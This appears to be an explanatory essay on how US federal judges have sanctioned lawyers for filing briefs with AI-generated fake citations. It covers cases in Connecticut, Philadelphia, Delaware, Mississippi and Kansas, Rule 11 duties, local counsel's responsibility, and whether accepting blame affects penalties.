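Some lawyers have tried this excuse themselves after filing briefs with cases or quotations that an AI system had invented. The excuse is hard to use in American federal courts, because a lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. One lawyer told a Connecticut judge that he had "trusted a tool", according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025). In early 2026, another judge in the state sanctioned him over a different brief that contained invented quotations. Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse* reports that the judge ordered him to take three hours of training and publish what he had learned, but did not fine him.

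In January 2026, a federal judge in Philadelphia ruled on two lawyers who had signed a brief with at least eight invented citations. Tort Talk's *More Attorneys In Trouble for AI Hallucinations in Citations in Brief* (2026) says a law clerk had allegedly drafted it with AI, and neither lawyer reviewed it thoroughly. The citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026). Such a reputation is a fairly good reason to think an adviser competent, but the judge still found that both lawyers had broken Rule 11.

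The two lawyers received different penalties. One blamed the schedule and fired the clerk, while the other, who was local counsel, took responsibility and completed training on AI, as eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) describes. The lawyer who fired the clerk had to pay $4,000 to a legal aid nonprofit. The local counsel paid nothing, but had to send the ruling and his AI policy to a local lawyers' group. He could not excuse himself just by saying that someone else wrote the brief. Kearney explained in *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc* (2026) that lawyers admitted to that court swear to ensure that colleagues from elsewhere follow its rules.

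A federal magistrate judge in Delaware reached a similar result in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with nonexistent AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

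Another Delaware ruling, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, shows this reasoning in more detail, although it concerned careless drafting and not invented cases. A patent lawyer had drafted a brief with an AI tool, jumped between sections while editing, and missed a page that argued for the wrong reading of a patent term. He told the court that he had not broken Rule 11, and compared his errors to arguments that a court rejects. Choe-Groves replied that they had wasted the other side's time. She declined to punish him because he had disclosed the errors quickly, had not been evasive and took full responsibility, but warned that further AI mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.

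Serving as local counsel does not in itself excuse a lawyer from checking a filing. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* reports that when both sides in a Mississippi case filed briefs with nonexistent citations, the judge also sanctioned local counsel for "rubberstamping" them. A lawyer's duty to check is also no weaker when several others sign the same filing. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated authorities had broken Rule 11, though it released one of them from further sanctions.

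Reported cases don't show how often courts punish lawyers for relying on AI, because an unknown number of invented citations go unnoticed and a large fine is more newsworthy than a quiet correction. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 after giving his opponents the "runaround". By contrast, a California judge refused to sanction a lawyer who had promptly corrected her brief (Mealey's, *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation*, 2026), and an Indiana judge rejected a recommended $7,500 sanction (Konnath, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, 2026).

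These cases also can't show how much accepting responsibility helps. The local lawyers who escaped fines in Philadelphia and Delaware had apologised, but they had probably also done less of the drafting, and either could explain the leniency. A fairer comparison would need lawyers who played the same part in the same kind of error but differed in whether they blamed the tool or themselves.
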